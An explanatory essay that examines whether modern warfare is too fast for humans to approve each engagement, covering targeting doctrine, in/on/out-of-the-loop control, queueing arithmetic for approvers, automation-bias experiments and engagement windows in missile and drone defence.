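# Is war now too fast for a human to approve each engagement?

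## What is the claim that war has become too fast for human approval of each target?

In most armed forces, a person decides whether to attack each target. That person may be a gunner or a general advised by a lawyer. In recent years, some senior officers and officials, most of them American, have argued that war is becoming too fast for this practice. Missiles arrive in minutes, drones attack in swarms, and targeting software that uses artificial intelligence (AI) proposes targets faster than a staff can examine each one.

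Both the worry and the machinery date back to the Cold War. Frank Kendall, who as Secretary of the US Air Force became one of the argument's bluntest advocates, worked the console of a HAWK anti-aircraft missile unit in Europe in 1973. It had a switch marked "automatic", he recalled in Breaking Defense's *Ethical Terminators, or how DoD learned to stop worrying and love AI* (2023), and with it on he could have sat and watched the unit shoot down aircraft. Commanders wanted such modes because they feared that the Soviet Union would send more bombers and missiles than people could track. The argument was first made about objects in an empty sky, but it now extends to vehicles, buildings and people on the ground, which are much harder to tell apart.

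### How a target reaches the person who approves it

An *engagement* is one attack on one target, or one interception of one incoming object. Suppose a surveillance drone films what may be a rocket launcher in a tree line. The staff watching the film have to find the object, fix its position and track it. In the next step, which American doctrine calls "target", the staff choose a weapon, check the rules and ask someone with authority for permission to fire. A crew then engages, and the staff assess the damage. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JP 3-60* (2018), the US manual on targeting, lists the steps from find to engage in this order. Soldiers call the whole sequence the kill chain.

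This is *dynamic* targeting, which handles targets that turn up during an operation. *Deliberate* targeting handles those planners knew about beforehand, such as a bridge or a headquarters, and follows a slower cycle. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JTS Student Guide* divides that cycle into six phases: the commander's objectives, target development, analysis of the available weapons, the commander's decision, mission planning and execution, and assessment.

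On either route, a target is for a time a *nomination*, which means that a person or software has proposed it for attack but nobody has approved it yet. In the deliberate cycle, approval comes in the fourth phase, often well before anyone fires. In dynamic targeting, it comes at the target step, perhaps only minutes or seconds before. Somebody should have identified the object by then. Italy's reservation to NATO's *AJP-3.9* (2016) places positive identification in the earlier fix step. The approver therefore judges a case prepared by other people or a machine.

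A person has time to approve an engagement if the *sensor-to-shooter time*, including the approval, is shorter than the *engagement window*. The sensor-to-shooter time runs from the detection of a target to firing. The engagement window runs from detection to the last moment at which a force can usefully engage the target. Software that speeds up finding and pinpointing targets can therefore leave more time for approval, provided that the force does not use the time saved to pursue more targets.

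### In the loop, on the loop, out of the loop

The usual terms come from the campaign group Human Rights Watch, which distinguishes three categories. With a human *in the loop*, the system cannot fire until a person authorises it. With a human *on the loop*, the system fires unless a supervising person stops it. With a human *out of the loop*, it selects targets and fires without human input. A contributor to The Cove, an Australian Army website for professional education, quotes these categories in a piece from about 2018, but thinks the last is badly named, since somebody always designs the weapon, sets its parameters and switches it on. He would call it "human-starts-the-loop", and he includes smart sea mines and the automatic modes of the Patriot and Aegis air-defence systems in it.

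The same weapon can move between these categories, as Kendall's switch shows. Some weapons that can already operate with full autonomy count as semi-autonomous "by doctrine and policy alone", according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*.

A human in the loop is also a weaker safeguard than it sounds, because the phrase doesn't specify how much one authorisation covers. In *per-engagement approval*, a person decides on each target before anyone uses force against it, while in *batch approval* a person authorises a group of targets in one decision. An officer who signs a list of forty buildings is in the loop for all forty strikes, but he has not given per-engagement approval unless he considered each building. A commander who puts an air-defence battery into automatic mode goes further than batch approval, since he authorises fire on any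 object of a certain class before anyone has seen it.

American policy does not require a human in the loop, although many people believe it does, as Horowitz (2025) points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*. Even the specialist press has been inconsistent. A Breaking Defense report on a 2021 speech described a human decision before any lethal attack on people as official policy, but the same outlet's *When AI makes a fatal mistake, who's to blame?* (2024) said the Pentagon had never required one. The governing policy, Directive 3000.09, calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and leaves "appropriate" open to interpretation. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered the secretary of defense to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*.

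### The argument in its proponents' words

General John Murray, then head of US Army Futures Command, made this case in April 2021 at a conference on the law of future war. He said that in Afghanistan and Iraq a military lawyer had always stood at the mapboard and had a say, but that a war of long-range missiles and robot swarms would not leave 30 seconds for such a conversation. He asked his audience to imagine a hundred or more drones flying in low and jamming American sensors to avoid detection until the last moment. Breaking Defense's *Artificial Intelligence, Lawyers And Laws Of War* reports that he asked whether a person could work out which to engage first and then "make 100 individual engagement decisions". Inside Defense reported that he also told the conference there would be "nuanced cases where humans just can't keep up".

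Murray's position was narrower than people who cite it suggest. He was discussing a swarm of machines, and he asked whether shooting at an unmanned object needed a human in the loop at all. He said a human had to take part in any decision to make a lethal attack on a person. He also described Project Convergence, a series of Army trials in the autumn of 2020, in which AI picked out possible targets in satellite images and passed them to artillery batteries in "tens of seconds", roughly sixty times faster than the traditional process, which took tens of minutes. A person still approved each order before it went to the guns.

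Kendall went further at the Reagan National Defense Forum on 2 December 2023, where he called time the critical parameter on the battlefield and said, "If the human is in the loop, you will lose." According to the U.S. Air Force's *DAF leaders emphasize adapting AI for warfighting success*, he said people could supervise the AI but would lose if they tried to intervene. That also removes most of the value of a human on the loop, because a supervisor who needs as long to stop a shot as to approve it gains nothing by supervising instead of approving.

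Kendall addressed the approval of each target more directly in another remark, quoted in The Week's *Artificial intelligence is reshaping military strategy and weaponry*: "Individual decisions versus not doing individual decisions is the difference between winning and losing." The Week digests other outlets' reporting, so this second-hand quotation deserves less weight than the Air Force's own account of the December speech, but Kendall makes the same point in both.

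A contributor to The Cipher Brief, a national-security site, made the most general version of the claim in 2026. He starts from the OODA loop, a standard military model of decision-making in which a fighter repeatedly observes, orients, decides and acts. He argues that AI can shrink the first two steps almost to nothing, but that as long as a person does the deciding, "the cycle runs at human speed", and an opponent who removes that person will run orders of magnitude faster. He still says people should keep making most of the decisions that matter. His figures come from computer security, where the average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and its first observed use by attackers fell below a month in 2025 and below a day in 2026. He gives no comparable figures for bombs and missiles.

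### Three claims inside one argument

Murray, Kendall and the Cipher Brief contributor make three different claims, and any one could be true while the other two are false.

The *window claim* is that the time available to decide in a single engagement is shorter than a person needs. Testing it requires the speed of the incoming object, the range at which sensors detect it, the time the interceptor or shell needs to reach it, and a measurement of how long a person takes to decide. More staff will not help, because ten officers cannot make one eight-second decision faster than one officer can.

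The *volume claim* is that targets arrive faster than the available people can decide on them, even though each target may leave ample time. If *n* approvers work in parallel and each decision takes *d* seconds, a force can decide on *n*/*d* targets per second. The claim requires targets to arrive faster than that for long enough that their windows close before the approvers can clear the backlog. Adding staff or shortening the target list does help here. Evidence for the claim has to show how many targets were nominated, how many people were there to judge them, how long a proper judgement takes, and whether the targets could have been struck later, as a headquarters building usually can.

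Under the *competition claim*, people could decide in time, but a side that waits for them loses to a side that does not. The claim is about *tempo*, the rate at which a force decides and acts, relative to its opponent's rate, so timing human decisions alone cannot settle it. Testing it would require contests between forces that differ only in whether they wait for human approval, and evidence that real opponents have given up that approval or plan to. Kendall's example in 2023 was a briefing on trials of piloted against unpiloted fighters, in which the AI won routinely because a good pilot needs a few tenths of a second to react and a machine about a microsecond. Those trials are evidence about who flies better in a dogfight, but they do not show that a person could not have approved the enemy aircraft as a target beforehand and left the flying to the machine.

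American policy distinguishes between the first two claims and limits where each applies. The 2023 directive exempts supervised autonomous weapons that defend a place against "time-critical or saturation attacks", meaning attacks that leave little time to respond or come in large numbers. The exemption covers only weapons that target equipment, according to Breaking Defense's review of 2023.

Speakers are less careful. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, has described negotiating in 2025 and 2026 with Anthropic, an AI company whose terms of use restricted what the military could do with its models. Two of his scenarios appear in Pirate Wires: a barrage of hypersonic missiles with "90 seconds to act", where the problem is too little time, and a swarm of hundreds of drones descending on a sleeping base, where the problem is too many targets. By his account, the company offered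 an exception for each. Michael then told it that exceptions would not be enough, because he could not foresee every use over the next twenty years, and the Pentagon asked for "all lawful use", according to SecurityWeek. That needs are hard to predict may be a fair point about contracts, but it has nothing to do with speed. Both scenarios involve defence against incoming machines, so they do not support a permission that also covers planned attacks on people.

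Two other arguments for autonomy are made alongside these three, and they are not about tempo either. The first is that a drone can lose its radio link. If the enemy has jammed its signal, it cannot receive an approval, no matter how much time its operator has had to think. A perfect link would solve this problem even in a fast battle. (The jamming in Murray's scenario is different because it blinds sensors, and so shortens the window.) The second argument is about accuracy. In July 2026 Kendall told a roundtable that once AI is better than a person at deciding whom to kill, one should "let the AI do it" (Military Times, *Let the AI do it*, 2026). That argument, if correct, would also apply in a slow war.

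### The replies, and the argument set out in full

Critics of the argument from speed reply that militaries partly choose the tempo. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Military Times, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's own 2023 AI strategy listed fast kill chains as a goal. Critics also reply that killing faster is not a military necessity. Under that legal principle, a military may use the force needed to defeat an enemy unless the law of war forbids it.

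Someone who accepts the window claim for missile defence can still make the first reply. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) asks Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal engagement, with an exclusion for time-critical defensive systems and waivers for commanders. Five seconds is very little time, but the proposal rests on the idea that a legislature can set the speed of engagements.

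A further doubt is whether requiring human approval gives a person real control. "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control," Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told a congressional hearing in September 2026. The Cipher Brief contributor, who starts from the opposite side, agrees with her. He writes that much of the purpose of having a reviewer is lost unless the reviewer redoes the machine's work, but redoing it defeats much of the purpose of having the machine. So the time a person "needs to decide" has to include enough time to reach a decision that could be a refusal. If a click counted as a decision, hardly any engagement would be too fast for human approval.

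With that settled, the argument runs as follows.

1. In some engagements the window is shorter than a person needs to decide (the window claim).
2. In others, targets arrive faster than the available people can decide on them (the volume claim).
3. In the rest, people could decide in time, but a side that waits for them loses to a side that does not (the competition claim).
4. The enemy, or the physics of the weapons, imposes this tempo; the force has not chosen it.
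5. No lesser remedy, such as more approvers, earlier warning or fewer targets, would make room for per-engagement approval at a bearable cost.
6. The engagements that a force would lose or delay by waiting for approval matter to the outcome of the war, or to the lives of those it defends.
7. The law of war permits a force to attack without per-engagement approval for the sake of speed.

Conclusion: armed forces must give up per-engagement approval.

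The first three premises cover different kinds of engagement, and each supports the conclusion only for the kind it covers. Accepting premise 1 for anti-ship missiles gives a navy no reason yet to change how it approves a strike on a house. The Cove contributor thought human approval hopeless against a salvo of missiles, but in the same essay he called a human in the loop "the only acceptable system" for the drone strikes of his day, where operators had minutes or hours. The argument needs premise 3 to extend from missile defence to war in general, and the support for premise 3 so far consists of dogfight trials, an analogy with computer security and a prediction about what adversaries will do. Kendall made that prediction in 2024, saying that America's opponents would field such weapons without regard to civilian harm and would relax their limits further as the fighting grew harder.

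## How many engagements can people approve in an hour, and how well?

Whether people can keep up with a list of targets is partly a matter of division. Suppose a force has to decide on *N* targets in a period *T*, and keeps *c* approvers on duty throughout. The time available for each decision is then

*t* = *T* × *c* / *N*

A headquarters with 20 approvers on duty can spend 28.8 minutes on each target if it wants to strike 1,000 in 24 hours. A list of that length is realistic, since the United States attacked thousands of targets in Iran within a short period in 2026, according to Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin's *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026). The time available per target is very different in other cases.

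| Targets | Period | Approvers on duty | Time per decision | Decisions per approver per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 24 hours | 20 | 28.8 minutes | 2 |
| 1,000 | 24 hours | 2 | 2.9 minutes | 21 |
| 1,000 | 1 hour | 20 | 72 seconds | 50 |
| 100 | 1 minute | 10 | 6 seconds | 600 |
| 100 | 1 minute | 1 | 0.6 seconds | 6,000 |

In half an hour an approver can read the file on a target, study the imagery and telephone the analyst who found it. At that rate, a modest staff of about 20 approvers on duty around the clock could approve a thousand strikes a day one by one. Two approvers would have about three minutes for each strike and could do little more than check that the file was complete. These figures assume that nobody takes a break, so they are upper limits on what approvers can handle. Keeping 20 approvers at their desks around the clock takes at least 60 people on eight-hour shifts,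 all with the authority to refuse a strike.

The 0.6 seconds in the last row is enough time for a reflex but not for a judgement. In *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) proposes a minimum of five seconds per decision and supports it with studies of drivers who had to take back control from an automated car. With less than about three seconds, the drivers could not form even a minimal picture of the situation, and their understanding kept improving up to about seven seconds. At five seconds a decision, one approver could get through 720 targets an hour. But an approver may have to find out who is inside a building, which is harder than seeing what is on the road. Under ARI's proposal, commanders would add time where civilians are near or the target is ambiguous.

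### Queues and engagement windows

Dividing time by targets also assumes that the targets arrive evenly spaced. In practice they bunch, and a queue forms. If *a* targets arrive each hour and each review takes *s* hours, then *c* approvers carry a load of

(*a* × *s*) / *c*

At a load of 1, the approvers are busy every minute, and above 1, the backlog grows as long as targets keep arriving. In the 24-hour case, about 42 targets arrive each hour. If each review takes 20 minutes, 20 approvers have a load of 0.69, which they can sustain. If each review takes 30 minutes, their load is 1.04, and about 40 targets have not been reviewed by the end of the day.

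The engagement window has to cover the wait in the queue as well as the review and the firing, so keeping the load below 1 is not enough. The simplest textbook queue has one approver, with arrivals and review times that both vary at random. If a review takes three minutes on average, the average wait before it begins is three minutes at a load of 0.5, 12 minutes at 0.8 and 57 minutes at 0.95. If each case can wait at most ten minutes, about 41 per cent will wait too long at a load of 0.8 when the approver takes every case in order, even though he is idle for a fifth of his shift.

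Part of the remedy is to have approvers share a queue. If ten approvers do so at the same load of 0.8, the average wait falls to about 37 seconds, and only about one target in 2,000 waits more than ten minutes. Waits do not fall if each of the ten serves a separate unit. However, an approver who shares a queue will often judge targets in a place he does not know.

Engineers who work with robots face the same difficulty. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) estimates that one operator looking after ten laboratory robots would be busy between 8.5 and 31 per cent of the time, depending on the task, but adds that such averages "do not bound simultaneous alerts or waiting times". In a drone swarm, nearly all the alerts are simultaneous. An approver who spends six seconds on each of 100 drones needs ten minutes. With only one minute, the approver can judge ten drones, and the other 90 get past. Giving every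 drone 30 seconds within that minute would take 50 approvers, who would also have to agree on who judges which drone.

### What a force can change

Five things in this arithmetic can change, and their effects differ. The force that makes 1,000 decisions an hour with 20 people has 72 seconds for each. If its commander wants five minutes, he could raise the number of approvers to 84, or keep his 20 and cut the nominations to 240 an hour. He could also find out how many of the targets will still be there tomorrow. If all of them will, he can spread the 1,000 decisions over 24 hours, which gives the same 20 people 28.8 minutes for each.

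A fourth possibility is to make each review quicker. Software can do some of this without weakening judgement, by gathering the imagery, the map and the list of nearby schools that an approver would otherwise have to find. But software also speeds up the search for targets. Kahn and colleagues cite an estimate that a US Army corps using the Maven Smart System, which fuses sensor data and identifies targets, performed as well with 20 people as a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 in the Iraq war of 2003. Most of the jobs saved here are in finding and processing targets. If targets become easier to nominate but the number of people who can reject them stays the same, each of those people will have more to review.

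The fifth is to approve targets in groups. With groups of ten, the approvers make 100 decisions an hour and have 12 minutes for each, which is still 72 seconds a target. Group approval saves time only on checking facts that the targets have in common. One careful check may be enough for ten tanks in one column, which share nearly everything that matters to the decision, but ten apartment buildings share very little because each has its own occupants.

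### How many machines one person can supervise

Researchers on unmanned vehicles approached the limit from another direction, by asking how many machines one operator can handle. They call the answer *fan-out*. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) gives the standard formula, which goes back to work by Olsen and Goodrich in 2003:

fan-out = (*NT* + *IT*) / *IT*

*NT*, the neglect time, is how long a machine can run without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable level. *IT*, the interaction time, is how long the operator needs to attend to the machine. A drone that can fly alone for nine minutes and then needs one minute of attention has a fan-out of ten. Fan-out is the number of machines that brings the operator's load in the queue formula to exactly 1.

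Measured values of fan-out, the number of robots one person can control at once, tend to be modest. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) reports that Olsen and Wood had people direct simulated robots in a search task and found that the benefit of extra robots levelled off at about eight. They suspected that the figure depended heavily on the task. *FleetScape* (2026) describes a mixed-reality table for controlling drone fleets. In pilot studies, operators took about 5 seconds to deal with a drone ready for take-off, 38 seconds to take manual control and 51 seconds to plan a new route, and each drone needed attention about every 263 seconds. Since take-offs made up half of the interactions, those figures imply a fan-out of between nine and twelve.

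Even these numbers are optimistic. Mary Cummings, whose group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) did much of the early work on military operators, pointed out that a drone also spends time waiting for a person. Course slides from MIT distinguish the time an operator takes to understand and solve a problem, the time a drone waits while the operator deals with others, and the time before the operator responds to a new situation. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) added these waits to the model, which reduced the predicted capacity by up to 67 per cent. Most of the reduction came from operators losing track of the situation.

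Cummings and Mitchell's study also included a form of human-on-the-loop control, "management by exception", in which the automation proceeds on its own and the operator steps in only when something looks wrong. Capacity was still 36 per cent lower than the model without waits had predicted, even though this mode should have removed most of the queueing, because operators were slow to notice what needed their attention. A human on the loop can therefore supervise more machines than a human in the loop, but not an unlimited number.

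Fan-out accounts for the attention that routine tasks need, such as steering a drone around an obstacle. If the operator must also approve each machine's attacks, the interaction time has to include that judgement, and the fan-out drops. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* notes that fan-out rises again when one command goes to many robots at once. But this also makes the unit of approval larger, with the same drawback where the targets differ.

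### What haste and machine advice do to judgement

The arithmetic so far has considered only whether people finish a decision. Experiments are needed to show how well they decide, and much of the early work used tasks similar to targeting. Cummings ran simulations with an interface for the Tactical Tomahawk, a cruise missile that controllers can redirect in flight. One screen showed missiles and targets on a map, with a bar for the time and fuel each missile had left, and another supported the decision to retarget. In a simulation of one operator supervising several drones, Cummings and Mitchell found that more automated help changed how people worked very little when the workload was low. Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues, in *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, asked people to match missiles to missions and tightened the time limits towards the end. They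 expected hurried planners to rely more on the automation.

That expectation describes *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking. The largest experiment on it in a military setting is Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Each participant saw ten aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to say whether each belonged to their own country or an enemy, judging by the shape of the wings and tail. In most rounds they then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, which was right or wrong at random, and could change their answer. They changed it 23 per cent of the time, and more often in the harder rounds. Those with a moderate knowledge of AI relied on AI most. However, participants had good reason to take advice, because in practice rounds without a time limit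 they had got only 53 per cent right, and guessing would have scored about 50.

Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The cadets got 77 per cent of practice answers right, and the civilians 52 per cent. Across all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those where the advice was correct, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice 3.9 per cent of the time and civilians 9.0 per cent. For rounds in which the advice was wrong, and after adjusting for differences between the groups, Kahn and colleagues put the rates at 8.3 and 18.2 per cent.

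They also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials, and conclude that distrust of the machine is the more common fault. This finding is less secure, because the cadets' figure rests on 516 trials, roughly the number of all easier rounds with AI advice (half of 2,360 trials, times four-ninths, is 524). The figure therefore seems to include cadets who had already given the correct answer before the AI recommended it, and so had nothing to change.

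Neither aircraft experiment isolates the effect of time pressure, because the harder rounds also hid parts of the aircraft. A medical study provides better evidence. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 trained pathologists to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first unaided and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate beside each image. Half of the images in each session had a time limit. The AI improved the pathologists' results overall and offset some of the harm from time pressure. But in about 7 per cent of cases, a pathologist who had been right unaided was wrong with the AI's help. Under time pressure, pathologists gave more weight to the AI's estimate, which made these errors larger but not more frequent.

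With only 28 participants, the study could have missed a small rise in frequency, and Rosbach and colleagues note that earlier studies disagree about whether time pressure makes people rely more or less on automation. The result is also hard to apply to targeting. An estimate can be slightly or badly wrong, but an approver answers only yes or no, so a stronger influence from the machine shows only when it changes a refusal into an approval.

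More time does not by itself ensure that people check a machine's output well. Early in a US Army War College wargame in July 2025, a team asked an AI system for a plan and built its work around the answer. Half an hour later the players saw that the plan ignored a shortage of resources, but one of them still objected that "the machine said it was okay". Wilcox and Metcalf (2026) present the episode as a warning in *AI Command and Staff*, though they call their evidence anecdotal.

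### How far this resembles approving a target

The experimental task is easier than the real one in several ways. An aircraft in a survey has a correct identity, and the participant has a guide to its identifying features. Someone approving a strike has to decide whether a building is still a headquarters, whether a family has moved in downstairs, and whether the gain is worth the expected harm. These questions can't be settled with a guide to features, and the approver may never learn whether he was right.

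In the aircraft experiments, people also committed to an answer before they saw the recommendation, whereas an approver usually begins with the nomination and so has no earlier opinion to defend. The supposed AI was wrong half the time. A targeting system that an army keeps in service will presumably be right far more often, which makes its errors harder to catch. Kahn and colleagues cite a review in which people made more errors of this kind with automation that was consistently accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied. A 12-minute survey also cannot reproduce fatigue in the tenth hour of a night shift or pressure from a commander who is waiting for the strike.

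But approvers know that people may die, so they may be more careful than survey participants, who lose nothing by being careless. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers with no stake in the task, while all four that found no bias used experts on tasks from their own field. Three studies with experts and realistic tasks did find the bias, but in a much weaker form. However, CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* concludes from its case study of Airbus and Boeing cockpits that interface design contributes to the bias even among highly trained pilots.

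The experiments suggest that trained people reject most wrong advice when they have formed their own view first, even in ten seconds, if the information they need is in front of them. No experiment measured how many bad nominations an officer would stop with 72 seconds or 28.8 minutes per target, which a commander would need to know when choosing a strike rate.

### Moving the decision earlier

Approval becomes a formality under enough pressure. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes case-by-case human control as the strongest and slowest form of oversight, and the one that turns into rubber-stamping when there are many cases to review. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) gives a military example in which officers approved a system's targets in as little as twenty seconds, though Kahn and colleagues think the early reports of such reviews were probably mistaken. People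 who agree that this can happen draw opposite conclusions from it.

Robert Work, US Deputy Secretary of Defense from 2014 to 2017, argues that the human decision belongs earlier, with the commander who orders the attack. He makes the case in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), a paper for the think tank CNAS. His best example is the CBU-105, a bomb that glides to a group of vehicles and releases 40 small warheads, each of which finds an armoured vehicle with its own laser and infrared sensors. Only seconds pass between release and impact. Putting a human in the loop for every warhead would take 40 operators, each watching one. Work thinks this would be absurd, since a person has already chosen to attack that group of vehicles. Under his principles, only people may decide to start a sequence that could kill, but the weapon may then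 complete it without further oversight, within limits on target, area and time.

He says that close human involvement also has a poor record. By his account, mistaken identity caused about half of the civilian casualties that US forces inflicted in Afghanistan, and people made most of those mistakes.

An early decision is sound if the facts that would make the attack wrong can be known at the time and will not change before the weapon arrives. Work's history of such weapons gives examples on both sides. The CAPTOR mine, which the US Navy fielded in 1979, lay anchored in deep water and released a torpedo when it detected the sound of a hostile submarine. A decision to use it was still sound weeks later because there were no civilians at that depth, the mine did not attack surface ships, and allied submarines knew where the minefields were. The LOCAAS, a small flying weapon for hunting mobile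 missile launchers, could search 62 square miles of land for anything that matched its library of targets. It passed its tests, but Pentagon leaders never fielded it because they feared it would hit the wrong thing, and the larger the area and the longer the search, the more they feared this. Work also requires anyone who authorises such a weapon to know enough about the place, including whether non-combatants are present. A commander can know that about a column of tanks in a desert, but hardly about a town that the weapon will reach in three hours.

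Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) take the idea further in *Meaningful Human Command*. They want to replace the phrase "meaningful human control", which usually means that an operator understands what a weapon is doing and has the time and means to intervene. They propose treating the machine as a subordinate under *mission command*, the practice in Western armies of telling junior officers what to achieve, and within what limits, but letting them choose the method. The commander would set the purpose, the limits and the acceptable risk, and the machine would act on its own within them. Devitt (2023) makes a related proposal that commanders write directives in advance for a range of situations, much as patients do for their medical care.

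Hepworth and colleagues give two main reasons against direct control. The first is jamming, which is a problem at any tempo. The second is that direct control gives up the speed that was the point of having the machine. This second reason assumes the competition claim, and nothing in the proposal tests that claim.

The comparison with junior officers is also weaker than it looks. A commander can leave an officer to act alone because they trust each other and understand the situation in the same way. A lieutenant who finds a wedding party at the target, for example, will usually realise that his orders did not foresee it. Hepworth and colleagues tabulate whether machines can satisfy the principles of mission command. They answer "No" for mutual trust and "Yes and No" for shared understanding, commander's intent and disciplined initiative. Wilcox and Metcalf also start from mission command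 but reach the opposite view. They argue that because it rests on human trust and judgement, it is a reason to keep AI from replacing the commander.

Moving the decision earlier also does little to help when software nominates a long list of buildings and people. Nobody knows what will be on the list when the commander gives his order, so he can only approve a rule, such as striking everything the software scores above a certain level. That can be a serious decision if he knows how often the software is wrong. With an error rate of 5 per cent and 1,000 targets, he would be accepting about 50 wrong strikes before seeing any of the targets. He has to justify accepting those 50, and neither Work's principles nor meaningful human command specifies how many would be too many.

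### Slowing the process until review is real

The other conclusion is that a force should protect the time for review and let the strike rate adjust, as Eli Talbert, a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist, argues in *The Triage Trap* (2026). The trap arises when software presents a single "best" target and discards the alternatives. Even a careful approver cannot correct this, because they may judge that target well and still never learn that a better one existed or that not striking was an option. Talbert distinguishes this from automation bias, in which people see the alternatives but give them too little weight. He proposes doctrine requiring the system to show competing hypotheses and its own uncertainty, even when that takes more time.

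For the review itself, he proposes that the person who finds a target should not be the one who authorises the attack. The software should hide its confidence score until the analyst has recorded a first judgement, and questioning a target should take no more clicks than approving it. Before a strike, the approver should say in one sentence why this target qualifies now, and if he cannot, the strike should wait. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* lists similar measures for civilian systems: people write down a reason when they agree as well as when they disagree, auditors check a sample of the agreements, and the system hides its recommendation until the person has judged the case. Hiding the recommendation is difficult in targeting, because an approver who sees a building on his screen already knows that the software has nominated it. A force could instead mix nominations it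 knows to be false into the queue and count how many its approvers refuse.

These measures are plausible, but the evidence for them comes mostly from fields other than targeting. Talbert himself expects that some would become formalities under pressure, and that none would survive in a unit whose officers earn promotion for speed and never for refusing. He also exempts missile defence and the interception of swarms, where he accepts that machines may have to act faster than people. He and Work therefore disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Both would let a weapon operate on its own against incoming machines, and both want someone to know who is near a target on land among civilians. They disagree about targets that could wait. Work leaves human control of the later steps to the commander's discretion, while Talbert would make some delay mandatory.

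Talbert says that well-placed friction adds minimal delay, but whether a force can absorb that delay depends on how much time its approvers have for each target. Suppose his measures add one minute to each review. If 20 approvers have 24 hours to review 1,000 targets, they have 28.8 minutes for each, so the extra minute doesn't reduce the number they can approve if reviews were taking less than 27.8 minutes. If they have only one hour, they have 72 seconds for each target, and a review that took all 72 would now take 132. The commander would need 17 more approvers to maintain the pace, or the original 20 could approve only 545 targets an hour.

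## Do missile salvos and incoming drone swarms leave time to approve each interception?

The argument that war is too fast for a human to approve each engagement is strongest in air and missile defence, because a crew with a missile coming at them cannot postpone the decision. An officer deciding whether to strike a building can usually take longer, since the building will not move. Armed forces accepted part of this argument decades ago, when they bought weapons that can fire without an order for each shot.

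### How much time the geometry leaves

Suppose a radar detects an object at a distance *R*, and the object flies straight towards it at a speed *v*. After *t* seconds the object is *R* − *vt* away. There is also a minimum distance, *m*, inside which interception no longer helps, because the weapon cannot hit anything so close or because the wreckage would strike the ship anyway. The object reaches that distance after

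*W* = (*R* − *m*) / *v*

and *W* is the engagement window. The examples below set *m* at zero, which makes every window slightly too long.

A sea-skimming missile flies a few metres above the water, so the curve of the earth hides it from a ship until it is close. Radar engineers estimate this detection range in kilometres as 4.12 × (√*a* + √*b*), where *a* is the height of the antenna and *b* the height of the missile, both in metres. An antenna 15 metres up can first detect a missile flying at 5 metres when it is about 25 km away. At 300 metres per second, a little below the speed of sound, the missile arrives 83 seconds later.

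| Incoming object | Speed | First seen at | Window | Distance flown in 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sea-skimming missile | 300 m/s | 25 km | 83 seconds | 3 km |
| Supersonic sea-skimming missile | 900 m/s | 25 km | 28 seconds | 9 km |
| Small jet drone | 150 m/s | 30 km | 200 seconds | 1.5 km |
| Propeller drone | 51 m/s | 30 km | 9.8 minutes | 0.5 km |
| Sea-skimming missile, seen from an aircraft at 3,000 metres | 300 m/s | 235 km | 13 minutes | 3 km |

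The crew cannot spend the whole window deciding, because the interceptor needs time to fly. The slower missile is 13 km from the ship 40 seconds after detection. To hit it there, an interceptor averaging 1,000 metres per second must launch 13 seconds earlier, which leaves the captain 27 seconds to confirm the track and decide. For the supersonic missile, the same calculation leaves about a third of a second, so the captain would have to accept an interception closer to the ship and probably only one attempt.

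A single propeller drone gives an approver nearly ten minutes to decide. If a hundred arrive together, one approver has about six seconds for each, and ten approvers have about a minute for each. Extra staff can therefore help with the number of slow drones, but they can't lengthen the short time a missile leaves for a decision. A large salvo of fast missiles raises both problems.

The last row of the table describes the same missile as the first. The enemy decides how fast it flies, but the defender can partly control how early he sees it. Keeping an aircraft on patrol is expensive, and its radar has to distinguish a small missile from the waves, but if it succeeds, the crew gains about twelve minutes.

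Detection can also fail altogether. On 1 March 2026 an Iranian drone killed six American soldiers at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait, and an Army investigation concluded that it had evaded the defences, according to MPR News' *Iranian drone that killed 6 soldiers in Kuwait evaded U.S. defenses* (2026). Arab Times' *Iran's Shahed Drone Killed 6 US Soldiers in Kuwait After Evading Defenses* (2026) reports that it was a jet-powered version of Iran's Shahed attack drone. A faster drone shortens the window, but radar never detected this one and no alarm sounded, according to Inquisitr's *Army assigns no blame in Kuwait drone strike that killed 6* (2026). With *R* at zero, neither a person nor a computer has any time to respond. The deadliest attack on American troops in the Iran war therefore supports the case for better sensors but doesn't show whether human approval is too slow.

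### What crews did in the Red Sea

Since late 2023, American destroyers in the Red Sea have faced missiles and drones fired by the Houthis, the Iranian-backed movement that controls much of Yemen. CBS News reported from the USS Mason in early 2024 that crews often had only seconds to decide whether to engage and with which weapon. Task & Purpose wrote that the crew of the USS Carney had "literal seconds" to detect a missile and decide how to engage it.

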